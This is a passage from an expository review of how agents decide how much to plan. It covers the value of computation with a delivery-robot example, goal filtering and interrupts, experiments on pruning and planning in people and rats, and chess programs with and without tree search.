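When the chance of a flood is 0.1, the robot avoids the underpass if it doesn't check. A check can help only by showing that the way is clear, which gains the robot 2, so a worse flood doesn't change the check's value. When the chance is 0.001, the robot would drive in without checking, so the value of a check rises with the damage a flood would do. The stakes therefore set only an upper limit on a check's value. Its actual value depends on how likely it is to change the choice and which mistake it would prevent.

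Hay and colleagues prove a related limit on thinking. If each computation lowers utility by c, the best policy performs at most V ÷ c computations on average, where V is the value of perfect information. For the robot, V is 1.8, so the limit is 18 when c is 0.1. Multiplying the utilities by 100 while keeping c the same raises the limit to 1,800. An unlucky agent may think for longer than average, because its evidence can keep cancelling out and the effort it has already spent is no reason to stop.

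An agent that stores only the totals 8 and 5 can't calculate any of these values, because the 5 could also stand for a guaranteed outcome, which would leave nothing to check. An agent that decides how much to think therefore needs either a record of how far its estimates might be wrong or a rule from someone who has taken that into account.

### Deciding whether to decide

Calculating that the camera was worth 1.8 took the robot time. In principle, the robot should therefore first work out whether that calculation is worth doing, and before that, whether working this out is worthwhile. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes this regress, in which optimal reasoning at one level requires a great deal of computation at the level above. Russell and Subramanian add in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving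 the original problem.

The usual workaround is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last before acting. Russell and Wefald used this one-step estimate in a program for the board game Othello. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, they call the assumption "untenable in general", but report that the program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which ones to examine. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) also reports good results with a one-step estimate.

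The one-step estimate fails with the blurred camera. If two independent looks both show a dry underpass, the chance of a flood falls to 0.02 and the short route becomes worth 9. This happens 45% of the time, so two looks together are worth 0.45, even though one alone is worth nothing. Each look reduces the payoff by 0.1, so the robot should start looking. But the one-step estimate values the first look at −0.1, so a robot that relies on it never starts. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the best policy does too, so the rule may stop too early but never too late.

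An agent can also learn which computations are worth doing. *Learning to select computations* treats reasoning as a decision problem in which the situations are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation carries a penalty. The robot could then learn the value of looking through the camera much as it learns the value of a route. But a learned average, like any cached value, doesn't adjust immediately when the stakes change. If looking has been worth 1.8 in the past, the robot will still use that figure on the first day it carries the more valuable parcels.

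The third approach is a rule that the designer fixes in advance, such as a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* describes programs that alternate between planning and moving by fixed rules. One always takes a single action before it plans again, while others always follow the whole path they have found so far. If the robot has a clear camera that costs 0.5 to use, its best rule is to look whenever the forecast chance of a flood is between about 1% and 75%. If the parcels become 100 times as valuable, somebody has to change these limits to about 0.01% and 99.75%.

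Russell and Subramanian give such rules a theoretical basis, which they call bounded optimality. They ask which program will do best on a given machine in a given environment, rather than asking an agent to find the best thought for each decision. The search for the best program can be long, but the designer carries it out before the agent has to act. This stops the regress, but it requires the designer to know what environment the agent will face.

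No approach has fully removed the difficulty. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent work still relies on one-step or other approximate solutions, or studies only small problems.

### Thinking where it may change the choice

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) describes a planner that combines a one-step estimate with the cached values from the previous section. The planner grows a tree one branch at a time, choosing which few branches to extend, and uses cached values at the ends of the branches.

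For each path in the tree, the planner stores an estimate of its value and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Looking one step further along a path may raise or lower its estimate. The gain from doing so is

E[ max(new estimate of this path, best other path) ] − best current path.

The gain from extending a path is positive only if the new estimate might change which path is best. The planner extends the path with the largest gain if that gain exceeds the loss from further planning, and otherwise it acts.

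Suppose the robot has four possible paths and a discount factor of 0.9. The method gives the following gains.

| Path | Estimated value | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Gain from one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 8 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| New estate | 5 | 10 | 0.64 |
| Old town | 5 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| Toll bridge | −5 | 10 | 0.002 |

The robot should think about the path through the new estate, because its estimate is uncertain and close enough to the highest that more thought could change the robot's choice. A planner that always extended the path with the highest estimate would study the main road, where it has almost nothing to learn. One that considered only uncertainty would be as likely to study the toll bridge, whose estimate is too low for it to have much chance of becoming the best path.

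Some popular search methods are poor at choosing which actions to simulate. Programs for the board game Go have used a method called UCT, whose rule for choosing branches comes from problems in which every trial has real consequences. UCT therefore avoids simulating actions that look bad, even though simulating them does no harm and may reveal something useful. Hay and colleagues found that rules based on the value of computation did better than UCT's rule, both on single choices and in Go.

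Sezener and colleagues calculate the reward an agent loses by spending time on a planning step by multiplying the step's duration by the agent's average reward per unit of time. If the robot earns 8 a minute and a step takes half a second, it loses about 0.07, so looking further into the new estate is worthwhile. If a step took six seconds, the robot would lose 0.8 and should set off on the main road instead.

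If all the robot's rewards were 100 times as large, the reward it gives up while planning would be too, so it would plan exactly as much as before. It plans more only when a choice matters more than usual. The earlier camera example gave a different result because the cost of looking stayed at 5 when the parcels became more valuable. A fixed cost is reasonable if it represents electricity or a fee. But if looking delays the next parcel, which is also 100 times as valuable, the loss from looking rises with the gain.

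In a simulated grid of 49 squares, an agent using the method started in the middle and had to reach one corner. It searched almost evenly in every direction at first, but mostly towards the goal after ten practice runs from each square. In another simulation, the agent tended to ignore branches that began with a large loss, as people had done in an earlier experiment. This saves effort but can make the agent miss a larger reward further along the same branch. In both simulations, the researchers drew the number of planning steps at random instead of letting the agent stop when the gain from more planning no longer justified the effort. The results are therefore better evidence for how the method chooses which options to explore than for how it decides when to stop.

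The calculation takes little time, because the planner can reuse most of the gains from one step to the next. But it relies on strong assumptions. The outcome of each action must be certain, which excludes the underpass, and the planner never considers the combined benefit of several further steps. The formal model also assumes that looking ahead reduces uncertainty only through discounting, so by this formula an agent that valued the future as much as the present would gain nothing from planning. Sezener and colleagues point out this consequence and give a more general formula that doesn't depend on discounting.

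Rare dangers are a further problem, because a planner decides how much to think based on the dangers it has already represented and may think least about those it has missed. After 100 dry trips through an underpass that floods one time in a thousand, the robot may record almost no uncertainty about the short route. The planner will then have no reason to think about the underpass, however destructive a flood would be.

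### Motives that compete for attention

Some designers have tried to direct an agent's attention without calculating a gain for each possible thought. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, start from the fact that people have many independent goals and can't think about all of them at once. They propose an agent that stores each goal with several descriptions:

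- *Importance* is how much the goal matters, either for itself or as a means to something else.
- *Urgency* is how the costs and benefits change with delay. At a quarter to five, someone who wants the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes left. A student who loses five points for each day that an essay is late faces a more gradual urgency.
- *Cost* is what the goal would require, including the time to plan for it.
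- *Opportunity* is whether the present situation makes the goal cheaper than usual.

Assessing a goal takes time, so each new goal first has to pass a filter. The agent considers the goal only if its insistence, a quick, rough measure of its importance and urgency, exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when the agent is busy with something important. Insistence is in effect the agent's guess, before it has thought about a goal, at how valuable it would be to think about it now.

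Beaudoin and Sloman illustrate the design with a simulated nursery. A central program, the nursemaid, directs simple robot nannies, which look after robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of charge or injure each other. A nanny that sees a baby near a ditch sends a signal that gets stronger the closer the baby is to the ditch. In one scenario, the nursemaid deals with an overcrowded area (signal strength 3), then turns to a baby with a low battery (strength 4). It breaks off when it notices that another baby is missing (strength 5). It asks all the nannies what they can see, and returns to the low battery while it waits for their replies. Meanwhile, it overlooks a second baby whose battery is also low.

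The nursemaid noticed the missing baby only because it kept its own record of which babies should be in the nursery. No nanny could have reported the baby missing, because it was probably somewhere no nanny could see it. An agent that relied entirely on incoming signals would have taken the lack of reports to mean that nothing was wrong.

Beaudoin and Sloman reject the idea that all goals have a value on one numerical scale. A committee member may oppose unfair discrimination on principle, without weighing it against anything. Someone may also be unable to compare a goal that serves their health with one that serves their friendships. Beaudoin and Sloman argue that if people did rate everything on one scale, their preferences would be transitive, which they say is "contrary to the facts". This argument is about people, and a designer might still want a machine to be more consistent. Their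 own filter depends on a single scale, since it has to compare the insistence of a low battery with that of a missing baby. The agent can leave some goals unranked by importance, but it still needs a single ranking to decide what to think about next.

With this design, an agent doesn't have to assess every goal fully. The design also explains why an agent might drop a plan halfway through. The proposal doesn't show whether the design would perform well, because Beaudoin was still writing the program.

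### Interrupts

An agent that commits to a plan avoids constant reconsideration, but it needs some way to stop when danger appears. In computing, an interrupt is a signal that makes a running process give way to another. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter that relates human emotions to artificial intelligence, credits Herbert Simon with proposing in the 1960s that emotions act as interrupts. On this theory, fear stops whatever a person is doing, turns their attention to the threat, and often triggers a ready-made response, such as freezing or running away.

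A robot with such a system needs to represent only a warning sign and what to do about it. This saves it from reconsidering its whole plan at every step and lets it act when there is no time to plan. The system can also protect the robot from dangers it could never learn about by trial and error, because the first mistake would destroy it.

The designer still has to decide how sensitive the alarm should be. Suppose the robot is about to enter the underpass. Stopping to look lowers its utility by 1, but avoids a loss of 48 if there is a flood. The robot should therefore stop whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 1 in 48, so a well-set alarm can be false most of the time. If a flood had a utility of −400, the limit would be 1 in 408. The robot needs neither figure, because the designer has already accounted for the stakes when setting the sensor.

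The setting can therefore become outdated. According to the chapter, people fear snakes and spiders more than cars, although cars are far more dangerous in a modern city. Likewise, a robot with a water alarm would drive into a gas-filled underpass without hesitating. An alarm can also go off so often that the agent never finishes anything. The agent can't simply learn to ignore it, because an alarm that the current plan could switch off would be useless when that plan was the problem.

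A planner whose world model leaves out gas would make the same mistake as the alarm, but an operator could correct the mistake by adding the danger to the model.

In *Features of Emotional Planning in Software Agents*, Rank, Petta and Trappl (2004) suggest combining emotion with planning. In their design, an emotion process judges whether an event is new, whether it helps or harms the agent's concerns, and whether the agent can cope with it. It can then interrupt the planner, change the planner's settings or create a new goal. The paper also describes a simulation by Matthias Scheutz that compared two kinds of agent searching for food. One kind had simple internal variables for states such as hunger and thirst, while the other had a memory and planned its routes. In some environments, the simpler agents were more likely to survive. They also did better than agents in which the two systems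 merely competed for control. This is evidence that simple control can beat planning in some environments, and that adding a planner doesn't automatically help.

### Emotions as a way to allocate time

Interrupts deal with sudden events, but an agent also has to decide how to divide its time when nothing is pressing. In *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, Gros (2021) argues that no agent can do this by calculating the utility of its whole future, because forecasting complex systems quickly becomes too demanding. He proposes that agents use emotions to divide their time instead, and gives a simple design for an artificial agent that can play Go or chess or join a chat.

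After each activity, the agent classifies the experience as satisfying, challenging or boring. For example, it might classify a game as boring if its estimated chance of winning never fell below 70%. The agent also has a "character", a set of target frequencies for these experiences, and it chooses how often to do each activity so that its overall experience matches these targets as closely as possible.

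| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Target | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The agent matches the target exactly if it plays Go three-quarters of the time and chess the rest. If a run of weak opponents gives it too many boring games, it can compensate by choosing Go more often for a while.

The agent explicitly represents its target and what each activity has been like, but not how good any outcome would be. This makes new activities easy to add, since the agent can judge a chat by the same criteria as a game. Gros shows how the agent could also pursue rewards, either as a separate aim or by treating a reward as another kind of experience with its own target frequency.

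Neither the target nor the records include the stakes of a particular game, so a challenging game played for nothing counts the same as an equally challenging one on which the agent's survival depends. The agent also classifies an activity only after finishing it, so it can't use this method to avoid a disaster it has never experienced. Even if it survived one, a single bad experience in a thousand would change its overall frequencies by only 0.001. Gros presents the design as rudimentary and says detailed tests have yet to be developed. His argument about forecasting counts against calculating every future consequence exactly, but not against approximate planners such as that of Sezener and colleagues, which calculate a few consequences and use stored values for the rest.

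## Experiments on how people and animals plan and value

People and many animals combine calculation with stored values, using few resources. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, point out that the brain uses far less energy than modern AI systems, and that chess experts probably consider far fewer positions than chess programs do. So an agent can choose sensibly without searching a whole planning tree. Experiments give some idea of what people and animals do instead.

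### Stopping at a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes. At each box, the volunteers chose between two keys, each leading to a different box, and each move gained or lost a fixed sum. They practised the routes before learning the sums. In each round, they saw how many moves they had to make, from two to eight, and tried to earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences. In half the rounds, the volunteers had to plan because they entered the last two to four moves together, without seeing the result of each one.

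Some moves brought a large loss but could lead to a gain of 140 pence. The loss was 70 pence for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 140 for a third. When the loss was 140 pence, volunteers could always avoid it with an equally good sequence of moves. When it was smaller, avoiding it could leave them with less money.

The researchers then compared several models of how the volunteers chose. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end predicted the volunteer's actual move 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fit improved when the model could stop at any step and ignore whatever came after. It improved again when the model had a separate probability of stopping at large losses. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, that probability was higher than the one for other moves. Computer scientists call cutting off part of a tree in this way pruning.

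Suppose someone stops thinking ahead 60% of the time after a large loss, and never stops otherwise. A loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70, but on average this person values it at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, so they would choose a sequence worth nothing over it.

Pruning and a dislike of losses can lead to the same choices. A loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 leaves a person 40 ahead. Someone who prunes the sequence by stopping at the loss values it at −100, but so does someone who considers both sums and feels the loss as if it were 240. To separate the two explanations, Huys and colleagues fitted models that let each volunteer weigh each sum differently. The volunteers weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but the models fitted better when they also included pruning.

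The volunteers pruned about as much when it cost them money as when it cost nothing, and Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex. A planner like that of Sezener and colleagues skips a path when more thought is unlikely to change its choice, so it should continue searching beyond a loss more often when the gain behind it is larger than the loss. However, with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

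The volunteers also seemed to mix cached values into their plans. From one box, they could lose 20 to reach another box that offered a large gain. With at least two moves left, they did this 90% of the time, which was usually right. With only one move left, they still took the loss about 40% of the time, even though they could no longer collect the gain and the other move would have earned them 20. The best-fitting model accounted for this with a learned attraction to boxes where they had done well before, and it predicted 91% of all choices.

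### Pruning and depression

In the same experiment, the more mild symptoms of depression healthy volunteers had, the more they pruned. But an earlier theory by Dayan and Huys predicted that depressed people would prune too little, spend too long on bad possibilities and come to see the world as worse than it is. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction on 30 depressed people who were not taking antidepressants and 31 healthy people.

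Both groups pruned to about the same extent. The Bayes factor was 0.272, so the results were about 3.7 times as likely if the groups didn't differ as if they did. Among the depressed participants, pruning didn't vary with the severity of symptoms. Faulkner and colleagues add that their later work also failed to reproduce the link with mild symptoms. But they used only a large loss of 140, so depressed people might still prune differently when doing so costs them money.

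The study supports pruning more strongly than it supports any link between pruning and depression. When participants had eight moves left, a model that considered every sequence predicted their choices no better than chance. These participants also weighed the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss, so a dislike of losses can't explain why they pruned. However, Faulkner and colleagues warn that this task makes it hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk.

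### Looking a few steps ahead

People also seem to give less weight to the later parts of a plan, even when the plan involves no large loss. In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked 116 people to find the exits of mazes in as few steps as possible. Each exit was equally likely to be under any of several hidden tiles. The tiles formed rooms, which people uncovered by walking to where they could see inside.

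In one maze, two rooms of six hidden tiles were each five steps away. In the compact room, the exit could be at most two steps from where the searcher first saw it, and in the long room it could be six. Suppose these distances average 1 and 3 steps, and that walking from one room to the other takes 10. The expected number of steps is then the same in either order:

- Compact room first: 5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (10 + 3) = 12.
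- Long room first: 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (10 + 1) = 12.

A planner that multiplies the later part of each sum by 0.8 gets 10.7 for the compact room and 10.9 for the long one, so it prefers the compact room, as did about 70% of people. Across all the mazes, people's first choices had a correlation of 0.81 with the predictions of the best planner with a shortened horizon, and 0.49 with those of exact expected utility.

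Rules that looked only one step ahead predicted people's choices almost as well in these small mazes. Kryven and colleagues therefore gave another 100 people larger mazes in which such rules couldn't distinguish between the first moves, and models that planned ahead did clearly better. The planning model whose predictions correlated best with people's choices misjudged probabilities instead of discounting later steps, so a short horizon may not be the whole explanation.

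### Breaking a trip into parts

Choosing an intermediate destination, or subgoal, also makes planning easier. Suppose a route has ten junctions with two exits each. A full search must consider 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. If the traveller already knows a good halfway point, two searches of five junctions each involve only 2 × 2⁵ = 64 half-routes. However, the traveller will miss the shortest route if it doesn't pass through the halfway point.

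Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, turn this trade-off into a theory of which subgoals people choose. They score a subgoal by adding the length of the resulting route to the time taken to find it, then averaging over all the trips a person might make, so a lower score is better. The best subgoal depends on how the person searches. A subgoal may even slow down someone who wanders at random, because they could have reached the goal without passing through it.

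To test the theory, the researchers analysed data from 806 people who had learned to get around one of 30 networks, each with eight places. After 30 longer trips, participants answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals. The researchers then measured how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did. The table gives the results for the questions that asked for a subgoal directly.

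| What the theory predicts people choose | Improvement over random choice (likelihood-ratio statistic) |
|---|---|
| Places that lie on many shortest routes | 5,598 |
| Places that save most, if people search a little deeper each time | 5,183 |
| Places that save most, if people search outwards in all directions | 4,413 |
| Places on the borders between regions that give the simplest description of the best routes | 3,930 |
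| Places on the borders between densely connected regions | 3,679 |
| Places they had visited most often | 3,223 |

The planning-cost theory matched people's answers better than the two theories about regions, but a simpler measure, the number of shortest routes that pass through a place, matched them better still. The planning-cost theory and this measure usually pick out similar places, so people may use the simpler measure as a substitute. It is unclear how they would estimate it. Calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, and simply remembering which places they had visited most would have produced a different pattern of answers.

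The evidence also depends heavily on participants' own reports of their subgoals. The instructions suggested that subgoals might help, which could have encouraged participants to use them. In 75.4% of cases where several routes were equally short, participants had taken one consistent with the subgoal they later named, a small but real increase over the 70.5% expected by chance.

### Thinking longer when it helps

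Shortcuts reduce the work of planning, but people still have to decide how long to plan. If they respond to the value of computation, they should think longer when more thought is likely to improve their choice. Russek and colleagues tested this prediction in about 12.5 million online chess games.

Researchers used a chess program to estimate the benefit of thinking in each position. The program chose one move after looking a single move ahead and another after looking 15 ahead. The benefit was the difference between the two moves in the chance of winning. For example, if the chance was 0.3 with the first move and 0.7 with the second, the benefit was 0.4. In one position, the move from the shallow search was to take a pawn with the queen, which allowed the opponent to force checkmate. The move from the deeper search was to offer an exchange of queens.

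Players spent longer on positions with a larger benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in games where players had one minute each, and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. Both increases are about 1% of a player's starting time. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit modestly more closely.

Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is large when several moves look about equally good and their values are uncertain. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer about uncertain positions even when the deeper search only confirmed the obvious move.

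The researchers estimated how much losing time reduced a player's chance of winning by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time on their clocks. Losing time reduced it more when a player had little left. An ideal player would think longer as the benefit of thinking rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and real players followed the same pattern. But they responded less than the ideal player to the time left on their own clocks, and were slowest when they had an intermediate amount left.

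Russek and colleagues don't claim that players calculate any of this. A player who slows down when two moves look equally good would produce much of the same pattern. The measure of benefit also combines how difficult a position is with how much depends on it. The study treats every win as worth the same, so it can't show whether players think harder when the game itself matters more.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

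Outcome devaluation is one form of the test that Dolan and Dayan describe, in which an animal has to respond to an outcome's new worth before experiencing it. Researchers might first train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses, but they withhold the food so that the rat can't learn the food's new worth from the result of pressing.

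A rat that is full or ill should press less if it uses the food's current value, but as much as before if it relies on a cached value. However, it may also press less because it feels different from how it did in training and is responding less to everything. Making an outcome more attractive avoids this ambiguity.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe an experiment from their laboratory in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Rats heard one tone before receiving sugar solution, another before receiving a solution three times as salty as seawater, and a third that predicted neither. The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that carries signals about motivation, and only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly.

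The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight. The rats had never lacked sodium before. When they heard the tones again, before tasting any more salt, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. The response to the other tones did not increase, so the rats weren't merely more excitable.

Rats' behaviour can change just as quickly. In related experiments, researchers gave rats a bitter or sour drink mixed with salt. Rats normally avoid the bitter or sour liquid on its own, but once these rats lacked sodium, they drank it eagerly, even though it no longer contained salt and they had not tasted salt since becoming deficient.

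A simple cached value can't explain this, because a value of, say, −1.3 for the salt tone wouldn't change until the rat tasted salt again. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the learned value using a number, κ, for the rat's present need. When the need is unchanged, κ is 1. The model has two versions:

- Multiplying the learned value by κ works when a need makes something good more or less attractive. With κ at 5, however, it would turn −1.3 into −6.5 and make salt even more repellent.
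- Adding the natural logarithm of κ can turn something bad into something good. With κ at 5, the value becomes −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3.

A negative multiplier would also make salt attractive, but it would reverse the order of all salty solutions, making the nastiest the best. Adding the same amount to each solution's value keeps them in order. Van Swieten and Bogacz's method would also work, because it allows a need to be positive or negative.

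None of these methods searches a large planning tree. The rat only has to remember that the tone leads to salt and combine this with a signal about its sodium level. But it could also be looking one step ahead, from the tone to the salt, and scoring the salt by the rat's current need, which would give the same result. The experiment therefore shows that a full search isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule out planning.

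The neurons' firing is also hard to interpret. Firing rates can't be negative, so a change from weak to strong firing doesn't show that the salt tone went from repelling the rat to attracting it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying by κ could explain the recordings taken alone.

Zhang and colleagues use the same model to explain addiction. In another experiment, rats learned that two cues in a row led to sugar. After repeated doses of amphetamine, or while the drug was active, neurons responded more strongly to the second cue, even though the rats had learned nothing new about the sugar. Zhang and colleagues argue that drugs can likewise increase the pull of a cue without making the reward more enjoyable. This would explain why some addicts seek a drug even when they don't expect much pleasure from it.

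### Feelings instead of computed values

All these explanations assume that the brain calculates some kind of value and acts on it. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav argues that feelings are the only kind of value needed to explain behaviour other than habits. On this account, every situation people imagine comes with a feeling, though perhaps a faint or fleeting one. Someone writing a grant application might imagine the pleasure of winning the grant, the dread of missing the deadline and the relief of stopping for lunch. People then do whatever they expect will improve their feelings most.

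Shenhav argues that the usual theories leave the origin of values unexplained. If values come from feelings, the brain somehow has to put feelings about meals, films and partners on a single scale, and if they come from elsewhere, it has to weigh them against feelings. He grants that these puzzles may have solutions, but thinks it simpler to do without separate values. He uses "feelings" to mean the constant sense of how good or bad things are, which people can also call up deliberately by imagining an outcome. He therefore doesn't think feelings are too rare or too involuntary to guide a complicated plan.

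Defenders of computed value can reply that a feeling is a summary of value. Some researchers have proposed that happiness reflects recent prediction errors, and that mood reflects how much reward a person expects from their surroundings. If so, dread of a deadline might be how it feels to expect a large loss. Shenhav's own account also resembles expected-utility maximisation, because in it people choose the actions they expect to lead to better feelings. He compares this sense of good and bad to what economists call experienced utility.

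The accounts still differ in some of their predictions. Shenhav holds that a feeling is stronger when its outcome is easier to bring to mind, so a vivid but improbable disaster could affect a choice more than its probability justifies. Addiction is harder for him to explain, because if Zhang and colleagues are right, people can seek a drug more without expecting to enjoy it more. He could answer that they are trying to escape an unpleasant craving, but to test this, researchers would have to measure the craving separately from the choice. Otherwise they could explain any choice by some feeling, just as an observer who is free to choose the utilities can make them fit any behaviour.

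### From brains to machines

An artificial agent doesn't need to take the same shortcuts as a person. A computer can score all 256 sequences in the six-box task in far less than a second, so it has no reason to prune there. It would need shortcuts to plan in chess or in a large city, but different ones from a person's might suit it better.

Most of the evidence about people comes from fitting models to their choices. A model that prunes its search may predict those choices well even if people reach them some other way. The recordings from rats are more direct, but they show only that value can be decoded from neural firing. Depleting a rat's sodium changes this firing but also much else in its body, so the experiment doesn't show that the rat uses the signal to choose.

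We also learn little about high stakes from the experiments on people. Volunteers in the six-box task could earn at most £20 for their performance, and the chess players risked only their ratings. People may plan quite differently when a mistake could ruin them.

The salt experiments bear most directly on whether an agent needs a built-in utility model. The rats had never lacked sodium, so they couldn't have learned from experience that salt would be worth more to them when they did. Evolution presumably supplied that link. An artificial agent has no such inheritance, so its designers must build in the link between a need and an outcome or make sure that training provides it. A delivery robot whose battery never ran low in training might have every charging point on its map and still fail to go to one when it needed power.

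## Game-playing systems with and without built-in planners

Researchers can remove the planner from a chess program, leave everything else alone and measure how much worse the program plays, which they can't do with a rat or a chess expert. They can also record all the activity inside a network that has no planner, alter any part of it and see whether the network's moves change. Games suit these experiments because their rules are exact and their outcomes are easy to score.

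### Tree search with learned values

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched ahead and scored positions using hand-written rules. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to score positions by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a value and a policy. The value is the expected result for the player to move, where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which indicates which moves to examine first.

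AlphaZero uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a planning tree one position at a time. Each round, or simulation, starts at the present position and at every branch follows the move with the highest score on the formula

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions evaluated so far after that move, and P is the probability the policy gives the move. N is the number of earlier simulations that passed through the current position, and n is the number of those that continued with this move. The constant c controls how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The search then averages the new value into Q for every move on the path, reversing the sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

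Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. One move has an average value of 0.20, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.20 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.26. Another has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits, so it scores 0.10 + 0.2 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.30. The next simulation follows the second move, which has a lower average value but far fewer visits.

After hundreds of simulations or more, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most. Training then adjusts the network's policy towards the visit counts and its value estimates towards the result of the game, so each search helps to improve the network that guides later searches. AlphaZero has a built-in utility model, since its designers fixed the utilities of a win, a draw and a loss and wrote the routine that uses the value estimates, although the estimates are learned in training.

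AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out where each move leads. Its successor, MuZero, learns a substitute for the rules. Given an internal description of a position and a possible move, it predicts the next internal description and the associated reward, value and policy, and it searches through these predictions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) classes the search in both systems as handcrafted, but AlphaZero's world model as known and MuZero's as learned. Designers can therefore let a system learn its world model, though MuZero's designers still supplied the search, the value output and the reward.

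### What a program loses without search

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues ran a tournament for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, each with and without search.

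| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A program playing from its policy alone evaluates the position once and takes the most probable move. A program playing from its value alone evaluates the position after each of the roughly 30 legal moves and chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This is a search one step deep, and it beats the policy in both programs. The full search uses about 13 times as many evaluations as the one-step search and adds another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. AlphaZero's policy alone would score about 2% against the complete program.

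Longer searches add strength, but with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network that rates 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card. The first 10,000 searches add 1,456 points, and the next 90,000 add only 137.

### Learning from a program that searches

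Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a network could play without searching if it learned from a program that does search. They took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move, so the 15.3 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of computing time. The researchers then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the estimates.

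For each legal move, the trained network assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chance. The program uses these probabilities to calculate the move's average winning chance, then plays the move with the highest average. It therefore compares expected utilities explicitly, but without a planning tree.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, rated 2299 in the tournament, about level with Leela's policy and 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. The network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training, so memorization can't explain the result. In online games, it rated 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but again 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites this gap of about 600 points as a reason not to rely on any single measure of strength. It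 also describes a training method that raised a network's puzzle score to 94.9% without making it better at winning games.

Later measurements suggest that good value estimates can matter more than search. *CHSM8* (2026) rates several programs against Stockfish and reports how long each program takes per move.

| Program | Search | Elo | Milliseconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2403 | 8 |
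| DeepMind transformer, 136 million | No | 2584 | 14 |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million | No | 2505 | 23 |
| ChessLFM | No | 1687 | 24 |
| ChessLFM | Yes | 2001 | 759 |

Search raises ChessLFM's rating by about 310 points and takes about 30 times as much computing time, but the rating is still at least 400 points below those of the networks that learned from Stockfish. The two larger DeepMind networks rank in the opposite order to the one Ruoss and colleagues found, so small differences between such ratings mean little.

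The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that a new network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. Leela kept its search, so the better network supplemented search rather than replacing it.

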